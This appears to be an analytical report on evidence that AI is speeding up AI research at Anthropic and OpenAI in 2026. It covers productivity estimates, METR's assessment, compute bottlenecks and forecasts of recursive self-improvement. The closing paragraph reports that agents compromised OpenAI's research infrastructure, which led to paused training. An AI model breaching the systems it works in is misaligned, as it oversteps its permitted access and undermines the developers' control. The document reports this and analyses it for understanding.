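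Anthropic also tests each new model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. However, people set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and the gain depends on how slow the original code was. AlphaEvolve cut training time by about 1% when it worked on the production code that Google uses to train Gemini.

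OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, compares how long the company's agents run with how long its researchers work. Until June, the agents ran for less time in total than the researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) says that by OpenAI's second report on the subject, in November, the median had risen to $2,400 a day and the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000.

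These figures measure effort, but the November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also estimates how often agents succeed. In October, agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

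The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and people are more likely to delegate what they expect an agent to manage, so it doesn't mean that agents could do 46% of OpenAI's research. The choice of tasks could also hide some of the improvement, because researchers tend to try harder ones as the agents get better.

### From more code to faster progress

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has worked out what eight times as much code might mean for research. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half of their time on code and half on everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. If both halves matter equally and AI speeds up only the coding, a researcher's output rises by a factor of

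8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Research also needs compute. Ryan Greenblatt, the author of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, has proposed a simple model for this:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If compute stays the same and labour becomes 2.8 times as productive, progress is 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. So an eightfold increase in code corresponds to less than a doubling in the speed of progress.

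Even this assumes that a line of AI code is worth as much as a line of human code. In a 2025 METR experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, and Kwa uses 1.83 as a shaky central estimate. People also ask AI for code that is barely useful, because asking takes so little effort. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as human code and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code. The table shows both steps for each assumption.

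| | Every line counts | AI code is 1.83 times as long | AI code is longer and half of it is nearly worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in useful code | 8 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Increase in a researcher's output | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Increase in the pace of progress | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Kwa thinks the true increase in a researcher's output was probably more than twofold, with 2.5-fold as a reasonable central estimate. That would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. All these numbers leave out any help AI gives with work other than coding, so they could be too low. They could also be too high if researchers now spend more time on code because it has become more fun.

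Another approach is to ask the researchers. The fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported came from a March 2026 poll. Redwood Research wanted to know what the question was and how long people spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and had similar doubts, citing the small sample and the way the company framed the questions. People are not very good at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

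A newer version of that experiment probably underestimates the benefit of AI. It assigned tasks at random to be done with or without AI, and METR (2026) found that developers held back tasks they would hate to do by hand. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore misses many of the cases where AI helps most.

A better test is whether research results are arriving sooner. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, examined public records for seven problems in which people compete to make an algorithm more efficient, including training a small language model quickly and playing chess. None showed a clear acceleration, although AI had contributed to two of them. There has since been a large improvement on one of the seven. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that multiplies very large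 matrices in about n^2.25 steps, where decades of human work had reached about n^2.37. That is a striking mathematical result, but it provides little evidence about whether the everyday engineering of AI models has sped up.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on progress inside a laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff investigated Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

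Its main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for the company's unreleased models. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on how one analyses the data. Other reasonable methods gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests this is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR settled on about twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

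This applies to tasks with a clear right answer. Models also get close to full marks on many of the tests, which makes further gains hard to see. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported later in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that METR's own staff have the same difficulty with public models.

Readers can't check the most important part of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company. But METR acknowledged that it could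 lose access in future if it criticised redactions. The findings deserve a good deal of weight, though less than they would if outsiders could repeat the analysis.

The unpublished evidence seems consistent with the public evidence. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

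Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for when progress reaches twice its fastest pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, the company announced that it had met this threshold. It based that conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed so far.

The size of the acceleration surprised some specialists. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). In spring 2026, Todd had similarly estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would speed up progress about 1.2 times. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had just shown about six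 months' worth of progress in two months, but Todd thought this was more likely a fluke or the result of unusually large training compute than the start of an acceleration. Anthropic credited the jump to human research.

Seven months later these explanations look weaker. The faster pace has lasted through several more models, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Another possible explanation is reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of these models. But they began to arrive around 2024, so METR's baseline already includes most of their effect.

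### Did AI cause the acceleration, or did more chips?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Its reasons are redacted. It thinks other factors mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

If AI did cause most of it, the effect on researchers must be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.) Her argument has three steps:

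1. Capability comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress, doubling the total without extra training compute takes algorithms that improve three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a factor of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and only the researchers speed up, they have to speed up by the square of that factor, so by 4 to 9 times.
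3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more effort. She therefore puts the figure at around 10 today.

This is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff now report informally. Cotra stresses that a factor of 10 is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passes, which is different from having ten times as many researchers. This makes it similar to the speed-up factor of a fast mind. By that measure, Anthropic would already have a small version of what Vinge and Hall imagined, though only in one occupation and with AI's help.

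The second step assumes that growth in compute for experiments did not speed up too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it almost certainly did. When researchers can test ten ideas in the time one used to take, chips for testing become more valuable, and a sensible company buys more or moves some from other uses. METR ruled out growth in the compute that trains final models, but not in the compute for experiments. Some of the employees METR interviewed described this change. One could now "spam 10 ideas" to see what worked, and another was limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

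Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also increases its research compute K times, progress speeds up by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of this and compute for 45%. METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. Dividing that 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

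The calculation assumes that an extra chip always costs the same. If additional compute gets more expensive, the company will buy less of it and AI deserves more of the credit. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rose 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic may also have been slow to move its chips, but he would be shocked if it had neglected a decision that laboratories think about constantly. OpenAI's account is consistent with his view. The company reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August and notes that its compute had also grown a lot.

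Tadepalli's arithmetic is probably right, but whether it contradicts METR depends on the question being asked. If the question is how fast Anthropic would be going had it never used AI, then AI's effect includes the chips Anthropic bought because AI made them useful, and 80% could be correct. The lower figure is the right one for judging whether the acceleration would continue if the supply of chips stopped growing, and therefore whether self-improvement could run on software alone.

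His reply also changes Cotra's estimate. If research compute grew by the same extra factor as researchers' productivity, researchers would need to be only 2 to 3 times as productive for algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, at least before the easy ideas run out. That is much closer to Kwa's 2.5 than to the 12 that staff report.

### What people still do

Both companies say that people choose the problems and judge the results, while AI does more and more of the work in between. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of research work and found that every type had grown between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. In September, OpenAI reported that in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in to help at least once.

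METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers there told METR that they had seen "signs of life" and that such contributions could come soon.

Nobody has a good test of research judgement, so it is hard to measure whether the gap is closing. Anthropic's best attempt used 129 real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem took a wrong turn. The company showed its models only what had happened before the wrong turn and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 51% of the time and those of Mythos Preview (April 2026) 64% of the time.

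This does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The company picked moments when it knew the researcher had chosen badly, so even a mediocre alternative would often win, and it acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because every model was tested on the same cases. But there were only 129 cases, so chance could move either figure by about eight points. The judge was also a Claude model, which may have favoured suggestions like its own.

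In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, for a strong model that does no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, for one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, shared their findings and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of roughly $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents were very good at raising a score, which is a large part of research, but the dispute is about other parts.

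The evidence on everyday work is weaker. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks at Anthropic, which have no clear specification, rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May 2026, again with Claude as the judge. Todd cites a spring survey of 18 Anthropic researchers in which only one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace a junior researcher or engineer. Four more gave it an even chance of doing so with three months of work on its scaffold. None had thought this possible with the previous model.

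Anthropic argues that AI's lack of research judgement may not hold progress back very much, because big new ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also thinks research taste might be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes.

The point about small steps is partly persuasive. Suppose that choosing directions takes up 5% of the work and AI does everything else instantly. Research could go up to 20 times faster under Amdahl's law, even if people never got any quicker at choosing. In practice, limited compute would keep the speedup below that. People also have to check what the AI produces, and Anthropic expects their reviews to become the bottleneck once Claude writes code faster than anyone can read it.

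The argument is weaker if poor judgement wastes a lot of compute. An agent that can't tell when an approach is failing, like those that worked on the unpublished NeurIPS papers, may use compute that a good researcher would have saved for something better. Good judgement therefore matters more when compute is scarce.

### Forecasts of full automation

*A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME in October, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic are both working towards self-improving AI while warning about its dangers. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, over one weekend in September, OpenAI published figures on its faster research and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

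OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It considers this goal met. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would still work under human supervision, so it would not be building its successor alone.

Others expect automation sooner. After METR's assessment, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead research there by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. This is a big change from his scepticism in the spring. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, updated its forecasts on 10 November. Its forecasters now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in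 2027 unless people deliberately slow down.

Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion about full recursive self-improvement, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

The doubters mostly point to compute. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that engineers who write code several times faster still have to wait for chips, electricity and clean data to find out whether an idea works. METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months, but Tadepalli thinks this is true only because Anthropic can keep adding more. As of September, Naam considered the whole loop far too weak to sustain itself, and in July Ord thought an intelligence explosion was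 credible but unlikely. Both gave these views before METR published its findings.

The forecasts for 2027 are based on fairly little data. METR measured only one change of pace, in which the rate of progress roughly doubled. Either a loop that keeps accelerating or a one-off gain from handing the coding to AI would produce such a change. After a one-off gain, progress would settle at the new rate, and ten years' worth of progress at the old rate would still take only about five. The case for continued acceleration depends mainly on the trend in what agents can do unaided, such as the doubling of OpenAI's success rate between March and October, and on METR's redacted evidence about bottlenecks.

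Companies could also slow down on purpose, but OpenAI's experience suggests that a partial slowdown may achieve less than it seems to. On 20 July 2026 it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused a type of training for its newest models for about two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The chips assigned to Astra-class models in these training experiments fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers moved compute to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.
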